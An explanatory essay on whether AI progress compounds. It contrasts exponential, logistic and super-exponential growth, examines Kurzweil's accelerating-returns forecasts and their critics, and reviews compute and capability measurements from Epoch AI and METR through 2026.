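# Whether AI Progress Compounds, and What That Means for the Pace of Change in a Lifetime

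## Adding, compounding and speeding up

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compounds if each year's gain grows with the level already reached, as the interest on a savings account grows with the balance. Many people conclude from this idea that the change they see today is the slowest they will ever see. Economists, forecasters and AI companies have started to test parts of this reasoning. They measure what AI systems can do, how much computing power goes into building them and how efficiently developers use it, and they try to estimate how much AI systems now contribute to building their successors.

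The conclusion that change will keep speeding up predates current AI systems. On 23 January 2018, Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that change had never come so fast and that "it will never be this slow again" (World Economic Forum, *Justin Trudeau's Davos address in full*, 2018). He was talking about technology and society at large, with automation and AI as the obvious current examples. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued something similar for years, calling it the law of accelerating returns.

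Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, makes what sounds like the same claim in his book *Co-Intelligence*: "This is the worst AI you will ever use". Stanford GSB (2024), Stanford's business school, listed a version of it among his rules for working with AI. In autumn 2026, Mollick wrote in his newsletter *One Useful Thing* that the sentence had stayed literally true. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model when he was writing the book. By his count, twenty other models have held the lead since, and 180 now outperform the original GPT-4.

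Mollick's sentence is about the level of AI, meaning how good the best available system is, while Trudeau's is about pace, meaning how much changes in a year. A level can keep rising while the pace falls, as a teenager keeps getting taller after the growth spurt ends. Today's AI would still be the worst anyone will ever use if AI improved by the same small amount every year, or by a smaller amount each year. When *Co-Intelligence* came out, Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online journal, reported that Mollick considered linear growth and exponential growth the two most likely futures. His sentence is true in both, but Trudeau's is false under linear growth, where next year brings exactly as much change as this year. So someone who has watched chatbots improve, and rightly expects them to keep improving, does not yet have a reason to expect them to improve faster.

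### Four shapes of growth

The table follows an invented quantity along four different paths. In every row it starts at 10 and reaches 20 after a year.

| Shape of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain in year 4 | Growth rate in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25% |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 100% |
| Super-exponential | 10 | 20 | 50 | 150 | 525 | 375 | 250% |
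| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 74 | 18 | 32% |

Additive progress gains the same amount each period, here 10. Exponential progress, or compounding, gains the same percentage of its current level each period, here 100%, so the quantity doubles every year. In super-exponential growth that percentage rises, here from 100% to 150%, 200% and 250%, and the doubling time shrinks from a year to under seven months. A logistic curve is shaped like a stretched S. It looks exponential while far below its ceiling, climbs most steeply at half the ceiling and then levels off. Its yearly gains in the table are 10, 16, 20 and 18.

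If *x* is the level, its rate of change is a constant *c* for additive growth and *rx* for exponential growth, where *r* is the growth rate. For super-exponential growth, the rate of change is still *rx*, but *r* rises over time. For logistic growth, it is *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling, and the term in brackets shrinks towards zero as *x* approaches *K*.

The last two columns show the absolute pace and the growth rate, which people confuse when they say that progress is accelerating. The absolute pace is how much a quantity changes in a year, in its own units. The growth rate is that change as a share of the level already reached. In the exponential row, the absolute pace rises from 10 to 80 while the growth rate stays at 100%, so progress accelerates only in absolute pace. The additive row has a constant absolute pace of 10, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 25%.

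The claim that today's change is the slowest we will ever see is about absolute pace. It would be true if growth continued at a steady rate, even if that rate never rose.

Trudeau's remark also made a claim about the past and a claim about the future, and the first gives little support to the second. In the third year of the logistic row, the quantity gains 20, more than in any earlier year. Someone could truthfully say that year that change had never been this fast, even though the quantity gains only 18 the next year.

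### Two ways to get the same curve

An exponential curve can arise in two ways, and most of the disagreement over AI's future is about which one applies.

One saver puts 100 dollars into an account that pays 10% interest and leaves it alone, so the balance grows to 110, 121 and then 133.10. Another also starts with 100 dollars, but her account pays no interest. Her salary keeps rising, and she pays in 10 dollars the first year, 11 the next and 12.10 the year after, so her balance matches the first saver's. If her salary then stops rising and she keeps paying in 12.10 a year, her balance grows additively. If she loses her job, it stops growing. The interest-bearing account keeps growing at 10% either way, because the balance itself produces the growth.

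AI capabilities can grow exponentially even if no AI system helps to build the next one, as long as companies can keep multiplying the money, chips and researchers they put into AI each year. Progress can also produce further progress. An AI system writes code or proposes experiments that help to build a new system, which is better at this work and speeds up the development of its own successor.

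*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls any arrangement of this second kind a feedback loop, because the system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. It reserves a stronger term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. As with the second saver's salary, the test is what would happen to the curve if people stopped adding more each year.

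Feedback alone does not guarantee exponential or faster growth, because discoveries can make later discoveries easier but also use up the easy ones. In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues present, the outcome depends on how much the yearly flow of improvements rises when existing technology gets 1% better and research effort stays the same. If the flow rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls gradually toward zero. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, which the paper calls a knife-edge case. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate climbs. The paper reports that the figure is well below 1% for traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth there has required ever more research effort, which makes those industries more like the saver with the rising salary than their smooth curves suggest.

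The speed at which AI capabilities grow is weak evidence for or against self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI makes later research more productive, after a delay, while further progress becomes harder. In this model, more compute, money or human effort can make capabilities grow faster without changing whether improvements amplify themselves from one generation of AI to the next. A system can also begin to amplify its own progress while the effect is still too small to distinguish from an ordinary speed-up. These results follow from Burtsev's assumptions, and he makes no forecast from them. To tell whether AI progress is amplifying itself, one would need to know how much each improvement adds to later research and how quickly that research gets harder.

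Some growth falls between the two cases. When a better AI model brings in more revenue and its developer spends it on more chips, people are multiplying the inputs, but earlier progress is paying for them. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their richer models, where higher economic output finances more compute and data. Whether this growth counts as self-sustaining depends on what one holds fixed. Their basic definition holds compute fixed, so it excludes loops that run through buying chips.

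### Measuring what goes in

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast quantity of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a better method or better data lets a developer reach the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

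Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A year later, better methods reach the same capability with a quarter of that amount, so algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The developer has also bought more chips and trains a new model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Effective compute is now 4 × 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is the amount the developer would have needed to build the new model with the old methods. This is a twelvefold increase, and if both improvements happen again the following year, the total increase is 144-fold. Effective compute can therefore compound even if AI doesn't help with the research.

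Anson Ho sets out the concept's limits in an essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The simple version assumes that a new method cuts compute by the same factor whether the training run is small or large, but some methods, which Ho calls scale-dependent, cut it by much more in large runs. Part of the gain that these methods seem to bring comes from the growth in compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it does not let a developer who has already used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP get beyond that level by using the same amount again.

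### Measuring what comes out

Effective compute is still an input. Twelve times as much of it does not make a model twelve times as capable, and it is not obvious what "twelve times as capable" would mean. Researchers mostly use one of two measures to chart capability itself.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines results from 41 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. It works out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

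METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in that unit, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works alone for two hours.

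With these measures, it is again hard to tell the four shapes apart. In the table above, the exponential and logistic rows stand at 40 and 36 after two years, a difference of a tenth. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, far more than that difference, so people have drawn different curves through the same points. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's data and places its steepest point in June 2025, which would mean that the slowdown had already begun. METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when a logistic curve is fitted to its early, exponential-looking stretch, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Since the logistic fit was published, horizons have passed 16 hours,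 the limit up to which METR trusts its current tasks, which is evidence against a plateau in 2025 but does not rule out a later one.

The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects that several charts Mollick has used to show exponential progress plot scores that cannot exceed 100%. It also reports that he once conceded on X that he "technically" meant logistic improvement. The objection to the charts is sound, but the ceiling is a limit of the test, and a model with a nearly perfect score may still be improving quickly at harder work. This is partly why Epoch AI built the ECI, which combines many tests.

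The choice of unit matters even without a ceiling. If the time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gains in hours grow from 1 to 2 to 4, but each step is one doubling, so the pace measured in doublings is constant. Ho's essay treats the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, which in effect counts doublings, as alternative ways to express capability. The same series of models could therefore show additive progress on the index and exponential progress in hours without contradiction. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of practical ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, a rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score on the ARC-AGI benchmark from 25% to 72%, but on the WeirdML benchmark only from 39% to 59%.

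## Why compounding would make today's pace the slowest

If a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, its yearly gain rises along with its level. If this year's level is *x* and the growth rate is *g*, this year's gain is *gx*. Next year starts from (1 + *g*)*x*, so next year's gain is *g*(1 + *g*)*x*, which is 1 + *g* times this year's. The yearly gain therefore grows at the same rate as the level, and as long as that growth lasts, every later year brings more change than this one.

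*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives the early Internet as an example. It grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers over two years in the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. The network quadrupled both times, but it added 60,000 computers in the first period and 60 million in the second, and the general public noticed only the second increase.

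Forecasts based on the current pace can be badly wrong when growth is exponential. Kurzweil (2005) recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* that by 1990 biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and they doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. The project finished on schedule. At a constant pace, it would have taken 10,000 years. If the amount transcribed doubled every year, it would take a little over 13 years, although the first seven would cover only about 1% of the genome.

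The claim that today's pace is the slowest holds for any positive growth rate, so someone can accept it without knowing how much the pace will increase. At 2% a year, the pace takes 35 years to double, and a person might hardly notice the difference. If the level doubles every year, the pace after ten years is about a thousand times today's.

### How little the claim needs

Compounding is enough to keep the pace of change rising, but the pace can also rise without it. A quantity that grows quadratically might follow the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Its yearly gains are 3, 5, 7 and 9, while its growth rate falls from 300% to 125%, 78% and 56%. Each year brings more change than any year before it and less than any year after it.

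The pace of change can keep increasing while the growth rate falls, as long as the rate doesn't fall too quickly. If a quantity grows by *g* this year, it will gain more next year only if next year's growth rate is above *g*/(1 + *g*). After a year of 100% growth, for example, the threshold is 50%. Under additive growth, the rate always equals the threshold, so the pace never changes. Evidence that AI's growth rate is falling would therefore not be enough to refute the claim that its pace will keep increasing.

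The claim also has a time limit, because "the slowest we will ever see" covers only the rest of a person's life. The pace can even peak and decline during that time, as long as it doesn't drop below today's. A 30-year-old who makes the claim today is therefore making a much bolder forecast than an 80-year-old who does.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil made the best-known prediction of this kind in a 2001 essay. He wrote that the 21st century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the 2001 rate, because he estimated that the rate was doubling every decade.

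A simple way to add up the century's progress is to treat each decade as if it ran entirely at its final rate. The first decade then runs at twice the starting rate and brings 20 years of progress. The second runs at four times the starting rate and brings 40, and the tenth runs at 1,024 times and brings 10,240. The total is 20,460 years. This is an overestimate, because each decade reaches its final rate only at the end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve 2<sup>*t*/10</sup> over 100 years, which is (10/ln 2) × (2<sup>10</sup> − 1), or about 14,760 years.

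Kurzweil's other figures suggest that he used the first method. In his essay, he also predicted a century of progress within 25 years. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave, says the next 90 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. In his 2005 book, he estimated that the progress of the whole 20th century equaled about 20 years of progress at the rate in 2000. The table compares these figures with the results of both methods.

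| Period | Kurzweil's figure, in years of progress | Using each decade's closing rate | Rate rising smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | about 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Next 25 years | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Next 90 years | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,370 |
| 21st century | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,760 |

The 2001 essay's figure of 25 years for the 20th century fits neither column, but the match is otherwise close enough that the closing-rate sum is the likely source. The shortcut inflates the totals by about 39%, which hardly matters for a figure that Kurzweil offered as an order of magnitude. It doesn't affect his statement that the 21st century would see roughly a thousand times as much change as the 20th, because with a doubling every decade, the ratio is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, with either method.

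The assumptions affect the total far more than the method does. If the rate doubled every 20 years, smooth growth would give about 890 years of progress over the century. If it doubled every ten years until 2050 and then stayed level, the total would be about 2,050. Half of the 14,760 years fall in the 2090s, so the headline figure depends mostly on the decades that people in 2001 knew least about.

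Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that people would make another 20 years of progress, at the rate in 2000, in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes this to mean that the time for each step keeps halving. The fifteenth step, equal to all the technological change of the 20th century, would then take about eight hours and come less than 28 years after the start, which Bess calls absurd. If the rate of progress instead doubles smoothly every ten years, the first three steps take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and after 28 years a step still takes 2.6. But Kurzweil encourages Bess's reading by also saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

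He expects exponential growth because of a feedback loop. In the essay's model of computing, the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and the yearly addition to that knowledge is proportional to the power of computers. Knowledge therefore grows by a fixed percentage each year. This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which amounts to the knife-edge case in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, where technology that is 1% better raises the flow of improvements by exactly 1%.

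Kurzweil found even faster growth. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century, and their speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and about every year by 2001. To reproduce this in his model, he assumed that spending on computation grows exponentially, independently of the rest of the model. So the extra acceleration comes from people putting in more money every year, like the saver whose salary keeps rising.

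### What counts as progress

Around 2002, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten worked out what Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century implies about the past. He explains in Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* that it means growth of about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, so humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. Felten took "progress" to have something to do with human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and concluded that the claim must be wildly wrong on any reasonable definition.

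Kurzweil could answer that Felten projects the ten-year doubling back over a million years, while his own essay describes it as the current rate and says that fundamental changes in the distant past took tens of thousands of years. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The essay equates the 20th century's progress with 25 years of progress at the rate in 2000. If the rate doubled over the 1990s, that decade would account for about seven of those years, or more than a quarter of the century's progress. That share is hard to believe for medicine or transport, since the century began before antibiotics and passenger flights, though for computing it is if anything too low.

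The essay defines the rate that doubles as the "paradigm shift rate", meaning how quickly one fundamental approach to a technical problem replaces another. The number of these replacements may well double every decade. But unless someone weights each one by importance, a new type of computer memory counts as much as the steam engine, and Felten's question was about importance.

In TCS Daily (2005), the economist Arnold Kling tried defining the rate of innovation by productivity growth, which people could check. If innovation drives productivity and its rate doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. It would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade after that. By 2025, productivity would be more than seven times its 2005 level, and average income would have risen from $35,000 to over $250,000 in 2005 dollars.

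Kling doubled the growth rate, but it makes at least as much sense to read Kurzweil's statement as a claim about absolute pace. A commenter on Econlib (2005), where Kling invited discussion of his article, made a similar point with a small table in which each decade's increase is twice the previous decade's. If the annual gain in productivity starts at 3.5% of the 2005 level and doubles every decade, productivity in 2025 is about 2.5 times what it was in 2005. This forecast is much milder than Kling's, but it also failed, because American productivity has not even doubled since 2005.

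The failure counts against the idea that economic progress doubles its pace every decade, but technology may still have sped up. Barkley Rosser, another commenter on Kling's post, pointed out that patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth, as one would expect if research brings diminishing returns. So the pace of change in society may not follow the pace of technology. Anyone who says that progress is accelerating has to specify what kind, because computing can improve a thousandfold over the same decades in which income makes unremarkable gains.

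### A path with a ceiling

To illustrate exponential growth, Kurzweil describes a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than 1% of the water when the owner goes on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The story ends there, but an eighth doubling would be impossible because the lake is full. The spread of real lily pads would slow earlier, as they ran out of room, and look more like a logistic curve.

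Suppose a quantity is at 10% of its ceiling and would double every year if there were no ceiling. On a logistic curve, its pace is proportional to the share of the ceiling it has reached multiplied by the share that remains. That product is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 today and peaks halfway to the ceiling at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the pace never exceeds about 2.8 times today's. The table compares this path with an exponential one that doubles every year.

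| Years from now | Share of ceiling reached | Logistic pace (today = 1) | Exponential pace (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 31% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 3.2 | 50% | 2.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 78% | 1.9 | 32 |
| 6.3 | 90% | 1 | 81 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 1,024 |

The pace of change rises for about 3.2 years, so everything a person sees in that time supports the claim that change keeps speeding up. The pace then starts to fall but stays above today's for about another three years. During those years, a person who said today that the current pace was the slowest they would see is still right, but anyone who says the same in year four is immediately wrong. After about 6.3 years the pace is back to today's level. It keeps falling after that, and by year ten the quantity changes at a tenth of today's pace.

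Each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays the return to today's pace by less than seven years. If the quantity stands at 1% of its ceiling instead of 10%, the pace returns to today's level after 13 years, and at 0.1%, after 20. For today's pace to remain the slowest for 40 years, the ceiling would have to be about a million times today's level. If the quantity doubled only once a decade, a ceiling five times today's level would be enough.

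### Why early data cannot settle it

Kurzweil warns that people mistake exponential growth for a straight line because any short stretch of the curve looks straight. People can likewise mistake the early part of a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling *K*, for an exponential. Logistic growth multiplies the exponential growth rate by 1 − *x*/*K*, which is still 0.99 when *x* is 1% of *K*. Data from that early stage therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

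If a quantity starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every year, logistic growth multiplies it by 60 in six years, while exponential growth would multiply it by 64. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to show that gap. After ten years, the figures are 506 and 1,024, and the logistic curve has just reached its steepest point. That twofold difference is about the size of the error bars that METR gave for its past time horizons, so a single measurement with similar error could not show which curve the quantity was on, even as the slowdown began. A long series of measurements would do better, but mostly by detecting the slowdown as it happens.

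In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, one participant defends the exponential as a simple model that works locally, even if everyone knows its range is limited. Another replies that an S-curve works just as well locally and is hardly more complicated, while the exponential is bound to go wrong at some unspecified point. The choice makes little difference to a forecast for next year, but a claim about the rest of someone's life depends on when the exponential stops working.

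### Whether new technologies start new curves

Nobody in this debate thinks exponential growth lasts forever. Bess compares Kurzweil's trend to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer with a PhD in computational neuroscience, applies the argument to AI and lists five limits: computing power, algorithms, data, the speed of scientific experiments and the unpredictability of the world. For example, it says the largest gains in sorting algorithms came early, when QuickSort followed BubbleSort by three years, and that programmers have found only smaller improvements since. It also argues that an AI system could produce hypotheses quickly but would still have to wait for real-world experiments.

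The post concludes from these limits that AI will level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. It correctly points out that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, but knowing that a constraint exists doesn't tell us when it will bind. One commenter agrees that growth will probably follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above human level. The general rule that exponentials level off can't settle their disagreement about how high the ceiling is.

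Kurzweil answers that a limit on growth usually applies to a single technology. He accepts that rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, and that each way of building computers follows an S-curve. But when one approach nears its limit, people switch to another, and a new curve starts. By his count, computing had already gone through five approaches: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit, but he did not expect computing to approach it this century.

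A supply of new technologies is not enough to keep growth exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years. Long-run growth is exponential if each one multiplies the level already reached by ten, but only linear if each one adds the same amount as the last, even though each technology's own growth looked exponential at first. New technologies also have to take over before the old ones level off. Kurzweil points out stretches in his charts of communications and Internet growth where this didn't happen and progress flattened for a while. Someone who says during a steep stretch that change will never be this slow again may therefore be wrong for several years, until the next technology speeds it up.

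In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the history of the airspeed record. Three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. These successive curves kept the trend going for decades, as Kurzweil would expect, but it stopped when nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for the next generation. The last one reached about 3,500 km/h, a record that still stands.

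Even so, Alexander wrote the essay against people who use the S-curve to dismiss forecasts about AI. He argues that forecasters tend to predict the bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. Year after year, the World Energy Outlook forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but deployment kept growing. His third example is a logistic curve fitted to METR's data, which newer models soon overshot. Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail, but they do show that knowing a curve must bend is little help in predicting when it will.

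He argues that the best way to date it is to understand what drives the trend. An epidemic is predictable if one knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Forecasters understand some of AI's drivers, such as the cost of data centres, much better than others, such as how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages.

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as the default for people who don't trust any such model. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The 22% comes from a formula in which a trend of age *a* has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The chance of lasting 40 more years is 7/47, or about 15%, so by this rule the trend is unlikely to last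 for the rest of a young adult's life.

That 15% isn't quite the probability that today's pace is the slowest, since the pace could stay above today's level after the exponential trend ends. The 15% also depends heavily on the starting date. Kurzweil's chart of computing begins with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. If that trend has continued until now, it is 136 years old, and the same formula gives it a 77% chance of lasting another 40.

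## What capability measurements show

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. The two main measures of AI capability show very different gains between the models. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference of about 24 points. The table METR published in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, an updated version of its task suite, lists a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. That is a 61-fold increase, or nearly six doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about four points on the index.

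The index climbs roughly ten points a year, while the horizon, plotted in minutes, stays near the bottom of the chart for years and then rises sharply.

### Why one scale bends and the other does not

Much of the difference comes from the formulas behind the two measures. Both assume that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get harder. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it scales to match the ECI. The odds that a model answers a question correctly (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e<sup>*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>, where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability therefore multiplies the odds on a given question by the same factor.

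*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* reproduces METR's formula for the odds that a model completes a task, (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>, where *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the index and the horizon track the same ability, doubling the horizon adds a fixed number of points to the index, so a straight line on the index is an exponential curve in hours.

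Anyone can redraw a rising series in this way. Labeling each level of capability with the date a model first reached it makes progress a straight line by construction, and raising 2 to the power of each label makes it an exponential. Neither change affects the models' ranking. The scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but the shape of the curve depends on the spacing between scores, which needs separate justification.

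Nobody has found a quantity that measures the capability of AI systems the way energy measures the size of earthquakes. Earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 are evenly spaced on the magnitude scale, but each releases about 32 times as much energy as the one before. Seismologists can say that energy grows exponentially with magnitude because energy has a meaning apart from the scale. Two equal earthquakes, for example, together release twice the energy of one.

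Amounts measured in hours, dollars or FLOP can be added together. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes as many operations as two runs of 10<sup>25</sup>. A 20% rise in the ECI has no comparable meaning, because Epoch AI chose the zero point and the size of a point by convention. The time horizon is in hours, but they measure how long people need for a task. A model with a 40-hour horizon does not do 40 times as much work as a model with a one-hour horizon. A 40-hour task may consist of 40 hours of easy steps, or it may depend on one idea that few people would have.

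Researchers can use these measurements to test whether progress on the index has departed from a straight line, or equivalently whether the horizon's doubling time has changed. A steeper line would mean that the doubling time has shortened. They cannot determine from the measurements whether capability itself grows exponentially.

### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

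A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore scored each curve on models that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early models, checked its predictions against the following six months of data, then added the next model and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024.

Three of the four measures showed that progress had sped up. Overall, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. These models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got similar results when it counted only record-setting models, counted every main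 release from three large developers, or filled in values for the days between releases. More frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain the speedup. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, however, because developers also changed how they trained and ran their models in the same months.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules are one reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not recently trained their models for those conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

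The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use such checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The three results therefore support each other less than results from unrelated fields would. They are good evidence that AI progress has sped up on work that is easy to check, but weak evidence about anything else.

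### One step or continuing acceleration

Two straight lines with different slopes on a log scale describe a growth rate that rises once, around the time reasoning models appear, and then stays at its new level. Growth after the rise is faster but still exponential. If the acceleration continued, growth would be super-exponential, with each doubling quicker than the last.

The table compares two cases for a horizon that now takes four months to double. In one column, the doubling time stays at four months. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the next three take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months.

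| Months from now | Doubling time constant | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times today's level | 10 times |
| 24 | 64 times | about 400 times |
| 36 | 512 times | about 4 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | no finite value |

The shrinking doubling times never total more than 40 months, however many there are, so the second path reaches infinity on a fixed date. Something would have to stop the growth before then. Yet after a year the two paths differ by only about 30%, far less than the factor-of-two error bars on METR's past estimates. The speedup in 2024 is therefore not enough to tell which path progress is on.

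Epoch AI's study doesn't settle this either. On individual measures, several curves that steepen continuously predicted new models about as well as the two straight lines did. Epoch AI also says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

Scores since then look more like a step. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI. OpenAI released that model in September 2026, almost 13 months after GPT-5, so the frontier rose by about 15 points a year over that period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. If the latest model had scored about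 three points lower, most of that gap would disappear. At four points per doubling, 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest reading.

Anthropic may be an exception. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the change to AI's help with research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, but that those of its unreleased models rule this out.

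A second rise in slope so soon after the first would be evidence of continuing acceleration. But Ramez Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up has to improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier moves at a constant rate. The index for the frontier as a whole has so far shown no comparable increase in slope.

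### How much the doubling time depends on the start date

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on where the series begins. The table shows the figures from January 2026 and the annual growth each would produce.

| Models counted since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Starting the fit later gives a shorter doubling time because the curve steepened in 2024, and a line that begins in 2019 averages the slow and fast periods. The later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and people chose 2024 after seeing the curve bend there. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This matters little for the trend, because a 20% drop is only about a third of one doubling, and a horizon that doubles every 89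 days doubles about eight times in two years.

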